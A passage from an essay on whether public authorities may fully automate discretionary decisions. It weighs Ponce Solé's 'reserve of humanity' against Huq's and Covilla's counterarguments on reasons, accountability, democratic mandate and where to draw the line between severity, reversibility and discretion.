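If the grant had no hardship clause, all three laws would allow the first method. A French authority could probably automate even the hardship decision if it had fixed the criteria in advance and could explain them to Marta. In Italy, a person would have to decide in the second case, but the law on AI would not cover the first.

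Marta's remedies also differ. Under the AI Act, she can only get an explanation and complain to a market surveillance authority. Under the GDPR, she can complain to the data protection authority and claim compensation if the breach harmed her. A German administrative court can annul the refusal. The authority that refused her would then have to decide again, and an official who considered the boiler properly might still lawfully refuse her the €600.

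## The case for keeping some decisions with people, and the case against

German law would require an official to consider Marta's broken boiler, while the Estonian draft would have let software do it. Which approach is better depends partly on how well software can weigh such a circumstance, and partly on whether Marta is entitled to a decision by a person even if software would decide better. Arguments about what AI can do may become outdated as it improves, unlike arguments about what the state owes people, though some of the latter prove less than their supporters think.

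### The reserve of humanity

The Barcelona administrative lawyer Ponce Solé (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, argues for a "reserve of humanity", a set of decisions that the law keeps for people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The right to good administration obliges an authority with discretion to weigh all the relevant circumstances of each case with due care.
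2. A program that applies rules written in advance can't do this, because it ignores whatever its authors did not foresee.
3. A program that has learned from data can't do it either, because it lacks empathy and cannot make "abductive" inferences.
4. The authority must also listen to the person and give reasons, and software can do neither properly.
5. Therefore no program should exercise discretion by itself.

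AI may still assist an official, and it may decide alone where the law leaves no discretion and requires no hearing. Parliament could allow exceptions but would have to justify them.

The claim about rules written in advance is sound, and progress in AI does not weaken it. English courts call the problem "fettering". An authority may have a policy, but it must not refuse to listen to somebody who asks for an exception. Ponce Solé cites a 2015 case in which Spain's Supreme Court annulled part of a decree that had turned a discretionary review of medicine prices into a calculation with a single parameter. An official who follows a rigid instruction makes the same mistake, even without a computer.

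Abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, means reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Ponce Solé's lecture slides, *Some Considerations on the Relationship Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of someone who sees that a light does not work and guesses why. Similarly, an official who sees that Marta used no gas in January might guess that her boiler had broken, and ask her.

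Ponce Solé defines empathy as the ability to understand other people's difficulties and adapt one's behaviour to them. Ponce Solé argues that machines can only imitate empathy, as psychopaths do, because they do not fall ill, grow old or die. *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos* (Ponce Solé, 2025) restates the argument after the adoption of the AI Act and quotes the European Ombudsman's view that good administration involves "being humane and human".

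Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot Eliza in 1966, was disturbed to find people confiding in it. Ten years later, he listed jobs he thought machines should never take over. The slides reproduce his list, which includes judges and police officers but also customer service representatives.

### Which of these premises still hold

Ponce Solé tied the 2024 article to the technology of 2023 and did not expect that technology to change much in the short or medium term, but it has changed a great deal. Given a program that crashes or a patient's symptoms, the language models of late 2026 propose explanations, work out what each would imply and ask for the evidence that would decide between them. This is abduction by Peirce's definition, so it is no longer true that machines cannot make such inferences. The models still fail on some questions that people find easy, which is a reason to test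 them carefully.

Many programs that a benefits office might buy still cannot take into account circumstances that their inputs don't cover. A scoring model that reads twenty fields from a form cannot allow for a broken boiler if none of the fields concerns heating. An office that wants to automate hardship decisions should therefore have to show what its own system can take into account, rather than what the best model on the market can.

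The premise about empathy combines two claims. If empathy means understanding Marta's situation, a language model that reads her letter can identify what she is going through and which rules might help her. Covilla notes that the law already requires part of this under another name, because officials must examine the context of each case. If empathy means sharing her distress, the argument needs the further premise that an official who feels something decides better. Ponce Solé supports this premise with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's finding that people need emotions to reason well. That finding is about human brains and doesn't establish that a system built differently needs emotions too. An official who has only 12 seconds per file also won't share much of her distress.

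The right to be heard is similarly ambiguous. In 2024, Covilla considered it hard for algorithms to respond to a person's arguments, and suggested letting people name the points they wanted to raise and sending unusual ones to an official. Current models can answer a claimant's letter point by point. Whether Marta has then been heard, or has only received a relevant reply, depends on what a hearing is for, which testing the software cannot settle.

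The capability argument now rests mostly on precaution, which Ponce Solé also invokes. An authority that wants to automate discretion should have to prove that its system considers what an attentive official would. That rule is sensible, but it supports a reserve of human decisions that legislators review every few years, not a permanent one.

### Someone who answers for the decision

When a family loses its home because of a wrong decision, somebody should have to answer for it. A program can't, because it holds no office and has nothing to lose. Many people conclude that a person must make the decision.

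That inference is incomplete, because a town can hold its head of housing responsible for every refusal its software makes, just as ministers answer for decisions they never see. The argument also requires the premise that only the person who decided a case can properly answer for it.

The British school-leaving exams of 2020 are weaker support for that addition than they seem. An algorithm lowered thousands of pupils' grades, and Kastanas and Pavlidis describe the confusion that followed over whether the government, the exam regulator or the developers were responsible. A law that named one of them in advance would have removed most of the confusion without anybody having to grade each pupil individually.

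Ponce Solé cites McCann's worry that officials will hide behind the machine. They can do that even when the decision is formally theirs. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in the US state of Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. AI would draft each ruling from the hearing transcript and the evidence, and a human referee would sign it. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. The referee would be formally responsible for the ruling, but the procedure would make agreeing with the draft much easier than disagreeing.

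For most decisions, then, responsibility requires a named person with real power over the system, but not a person deciding each case. The argument for having a person decide each case is stronger when the state takes a child from its parents. An official who only approved the model knows nothing about the child, and many people think nobody should use such force without having to face what they are doing. Nobody can refute that view with accuracy figures. People who reject it will say that what matters to the child is ending up with the right family, not the official's moral burden. The two sides disagree about whether the state wrongs people by how it decides as well as by what it decides.

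### Reasons, and whether a person must give them

Fink and Finck explain in *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022) that the duty to give reasons under EU law exists mainly so that people can challenge decisions and courts can review them. They consider the duty a useful starting point for decisions made with AI, but find that it leaves several points unclear and that neither the data protection rules for EU institutions nor the draft AI Act resolved them.

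Both purposes depend on what the reasons contain. If Marta reads in a letter that the authority saw no hardship because she has €9,000 in savings, she can reply that the account belongs to her mother. She can make this appeal whether an official or a program wrote the letter, as long as the savings really were the reason for the decision.

That condition is hard to guarantee because a language model can write a fluent justification for a refusal that another program made for different reasons. Covilla concedes that such text follows patterns of wording rather than the actual reasoning, but adds that officials do not always state their true reasons either. Software is easier to check in one respect. A court can question an official about the savings but must largely trust the answer, whereas an expert can rerun the program without the savings and see whether the refusal stands.

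Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, want automated decisions to come with detailed reasons, especially about the information and data used, because nobody can review a decision without knowing what it was based on. Such reasons are probably the most useful thing the law could require for Marta. The proposal also shows that the two purposes hardly require a human author.

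The American legal scholar Huq (2020) goes further in *A Right to a Human Decision*, arguing that the demand for reasons cannot justify a right to a human decision. States often act without giving reasons, for example when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. Huq also argues that an algorithm has reasons behind it, because its designers deliberately chose its purpose and data. These arguments are weaker for European benefits, where authorities generally do have to give reasons for a refusal. The designers' choices explain why the program looks at savings, but not why it refused Marta.

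One argument for human decisions is that people are owed reasons *by a person*, because only a person can be persuaded or be ashamed of a bad reason. Solove and Matsumi (2023) similarly argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Huq replies that a machine may better protect people's dignity. A claimant who has to describe her debts to a hurried stranger may feel humiliated, and some users of a therapy chatbot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. He suspects that wanting to deal with a human is a habit the next generation may not share. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq in The Regulatory Review, likewise suggests that public preferences for human decisions may fade over time.

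That would matter for the right's political future. Shany (2023), who studies how advocates have justified new human rights, lists broad political support among the criteria, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem. But claimants also differ now, since some would rather type than talk and others want to meet someone in person. The argument from respect therefore supports a right to reach a person on request better than it supports a rule that a person must always decide.

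The GDPR contains such a right, and Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers it a failure on every count, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. Adam-Prassl wants the law to strengthen human agency in other ways, either alongside a human in the loop or instead of one. For Marta, that could mean seeing the data before the program decides and being able to add the boiler herself.

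### The case nobody foresaw

Suppose Marta's application arrives a day late because she was in hospital. People often make mistakes with forms and deadlines, and Ranchordás (2022) warns in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* that automation is removing the human habit of forgiving them.

Software can also detect that a case is exceptional, and it could be used to excuse some delays. For example, a language model can identify the explanation for a delay in a hospital's letter. The Spanish scholar Gamero, whom Ponce Solé quotes as an opponent, sees no objection in principle to using an algorithm to adapt decisions to individual circumstances.

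There is a good case for letting software apply known exceptions but leaving the authority to make new ones with people. The first official who excuses a late application because of a hospital stay is in effect changing the policy. Her superior can overrule her, and other applicants can cite the case. If a program makes the same change, it may apply it to ten thousand applications overnight, before anybody has considered whether it was right. However, the program has to detect a new kind of case to pass it to a person, and some of these cases look ordinary on a form.

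Huq accepts that human decisions can keep the law open to development, but thinks other institutions could do this just as well. An appeal court, for instance, could do so if enough people appealed. He also points out that many laws list exactly which facts count. If Marta's grant had only an income limit and no hardship clause, neither an official nor a program could take the boiler into account. The argument from unforeseen cases therefore applies only where the law leaves room to respond to them.

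### A mandate from parliament

Officials can refuse benefits because a law made by an elected parliament gives them that power, but a program has no such mandate of its own. Ponce Solé adapts a slogan from the American Revolution to demand "No Automation Without Representation". Parliament should decide where authorities may automate, under what limits and by what procedure, though it need not pass a separate law for every system.

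The democratic argument supports Section 35a's requirement of a legal basis, but not its ban on automating discretion. A parliament that knowingly authorises a program to decide has supplied the missing mandate, so the argument does not show that a person must decide.

This argument is stronger when the program learns from data. Suppose a statute lets "an AI system" assess hardship, and the supplier's training happens to make medical bills count twice as much as repairs. No legislator chose that weighting, and perhaps nobody at the authority knows about it. Galetta and Hofmann recommend that the law define fairly precisely in advance what a system may do. Officials also weigh things in ways that parliament never approved, but their habits differ and partly cancel out, while one supplier's weighting would apply to every claimant in the country.

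### Discretion that rests on correlations

Covilla argues that discretion does not always require a human mind. For example, a city's health office has to choose which fruit shops to inspect, and inspectors often go by hunch or by remembering who had rotten fruit last year. A model trained on past inspections can find such patterns at least as well, so Covilla would let it choose the shops with no human involvement.

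A decision should never be fully automated if it could harm a person's rights, involves a choice of policy, or requires working out causes in a particular context. Officials may use a model to choose which shop to inspect, but they must impose any fine themselves. In public procurement, they may use software to help draft the award criteria, but not to decide what the city buys or how much it spends. People should also decide appeals. The European Parliament proposed such a rule for the AI Act, but the final text does not contain it.

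Covilla would also vary how closely courts review automated decisions. Judges should examine a loan approval, which depends on subjective criteria, more closely than a parking fine. They should also trust software that the authority bought off the shelf less than software made for the task.

Covilla and Ponce Solé disagree less than this suggests. The reserve of humanity concerns formal decisions at the end of an administrative procedure, and choosing a shop to inspect normally comes earlier. Covilla also excludes decisions that harm rights, which covers much of what Ponce Solé wants to protect. They do disagree about decisions such as assigning teachers to state schools. Covilla thinks an explanation of how the algorithm works may be reason enough, provided a judge can check the result, though a teacher posted 300 kilometres from her children would probably expect more than that.

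Even using a model to choose which fruit shops to inspect can do some harm. If inspectors used to visit mainly shops owned by immigrants, most recorded violations will be at those shops, and the model will direct more inspectors to the same streets. No single visit harms anyone's rights, and an official properly signs each fine, but after two years these owners may have paid far more in fines than owners of equally dirty shops elsewhere.

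### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq wants to judge decisions by the errors of the whole system rather than by one moving story. He takes on the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious employee looked into it and found the mistake, which makes her case a very strong example in favor of human review.

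But Huq argues that if everyone who is refused can ask for a human reviewer, the Catherine Taylors will be joined by what he calls Elizabeth Taylors, people whom the system refused correctly but who have a persuasive story. The reviewer can't always tell them apart, and whether someone appeals may depend more on wealth and education than on the merits of the case. Review then corrects some errors and adds others, as it did in many of the experiments on overseers. The office also spends money on individual files that it could have spent on repairing the database. Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that rests on sound data, meets professional standards and respects due process, privacy and equality.

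The point about the database is strong because repairing it also helps everybody who was wrongly flagged and never complained. But Huq goes too far when he says that an erroneous decision does not by itself establish a legal or moral wrong. If a European statute entitles Marta to €600, refusing her is unlawful even if the program makes few mistakes overall, and a right to a well-calibrated system would not get her the money for her heating bill.

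Audits and individual review also depend on each other. Huq acknowledges that individual cases can help diagnose faults in a system, and an auditor who never hears from people like Taylor may not know where to look. His argument is therefore stronger against having a person make every initial decision than against letting people appeal to a human reviewer.

Huq would not let machines decide questions of cause and effect or questions with a moral component. He based the first exclusion on the technology of 2020 and expected that it might lapse within a decade, but he saw no prospect of the second lapsing. Today's language models argue competently about moral questions, but there is no agreed list of right answers to grade them against, so a high score can't settle whether they should decide such questions for others.

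### Judges compared with an algorithm

For defenders of human discretion, the most uncomfortable evidence comes from American federal courts. Sentencing guidelines bound federal judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. According to one study Huq cites, differences between judges then doubled, and being assigned a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew. The guidelines were written rules, not AI, and Huq acknowledges that unequal sentences are not automatically unjust. Still, giving judges more freedom to consider each defendant evidently also made sentences depend more on which judge was assigned.

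For a direct comparison, Huq cites a 2016 study by Richard Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes of people charged with domestic violence. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until the next court date. About 20% of those released offended again. The researchers calculated that machine-led decisions could have reduced that share to 10%.

Halving the rate would spare many victims. But the 10% is a projection, since no court had handed these decisions over. A decision-maker can also lower the rate among released defendants simply by releasing fewer people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that judges release 800 of 1,000 defendants and 160 of them (20%) offend again. An algorithm releases only 500 of those 800, and 50 of them (10%) offend again. Of the 300 additional people it detains, 110 would have offended again while on release and 190 would not. The algorithm's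 accuracy can't settle whether that is an improvement, because the answer depends on how people weigh liberty against safety.

Huq also mentions doubts about whether anyone can predict that a particular person will be violent. Researchers can observe reoffending only among people whom judges released, so they have to estimate how the rest would have behaved.

The study undermines the assumption that judges forecast better because they see the defendant in person, but it doesn't show that courts should follow the algorithm's forecast. Solove and Matsumi object to arguments that machines are better because human decisions are flawed, since these arguments leave out much of what deciding about people involves. A judge who used the algorithm's forecast would still have to decide how much risk justifies detention.

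### Three places to draw the line

A law that reserves some decisions for people needs a criterion for choosing them. Three possible criteria are whether the law leaves discretion to the decision-maker, how severely the decision affects people, and whether anyone can undo it.

| A person must decide if ... | Parking fine of €40 | Removing a child from a family | Asylum claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
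| the law leaves discretion | No, unless the authority may waive the fine | Yes | Unclear |
| the effect is severe | No | Yes | Yes |
| nobody can undo the harm | No | Yes | Yes for a refusal, at the latest before deportation |

The argument from **discretion** fits parking fines well. Issuing one takes little judgment, because the only question is whether the car was still there after the ticket ran out. Cameras already issue speeding fines in many countries with almost no human involvement. A driver who overstayed because of a heart attack can ask an official to waive the fine, if the law allows it.

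Asylum decisions show the weakness of this criterion. EU law entitles anyone who meets the definition of a refugee to that status, so strictly speaking the authority has no discretion. Yet it must judge whether an applicant with no documents is telling the truth and what would happen to them at home. Ponce Solé avoids the problem by counting many such judgements as discretion. The asylum case suggests that Galetta and Hofmann are right to think it almost impossible to separate genuine discretion from the other kinds of openness in legal language, and to consider it a poor basis for deciding where to allow automation.

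**Severity** gives the answers most people would expect in all three cases, but it needs careful wording because failing to act can do as much harm as acting. Suppose the law lets only a social worker remove a child, but a program scores incoming reports and nobody opens the low-scoring ones. A child whom the program wrongly rates as safe stays in danger, though no person decided to leave them there. A law that reserves removal decisions for people should therefore also reserve the decision to close a report. Small effects can also add up. A faulty camera that fines 50,000 drivers €40 each takes €2 million from them.

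**Reversibility** explains why the parking fine is the easy case, since the town can refund it. If a court returns a child after a year, the family has still lost that year. In asylum cases, reversibility depends on the stage of the procedure. A court can still correct a wrong refusal if the applicant may stay in the country during her appeal, but it may be too late once she has been deported.

But a decision is reversible in practice only if somebody contests it. Huq's observation about who appeals is a reason not to rely on reversibility alone. An applicant without a lawyer may miss the deadline to appeal, and the decision to refuse her application then becomes final even though no person has examined it.

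Severity is the best of the three criteria for choosing which decisions to reserve for people. Reversibility helps determine when the person must act, which is before the harm becomes permanent. Discretion matters for what that person must be free to do. A social worker needs to be able to choose support at home over removal, while someone checking a parking fine may only need to look at a photograph.

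For asylum, this would mean that a person decides every refusal before it takes effect. A state could still let software grant the clearest claims, which would shorten the wait for everyone else. Wrong grants also do harm, though. And an official who knows that the software did not grant a claim may take that as a hint to refuse it. The authority could reduce this risk by also giving officials some of the clear claims, without marking them.
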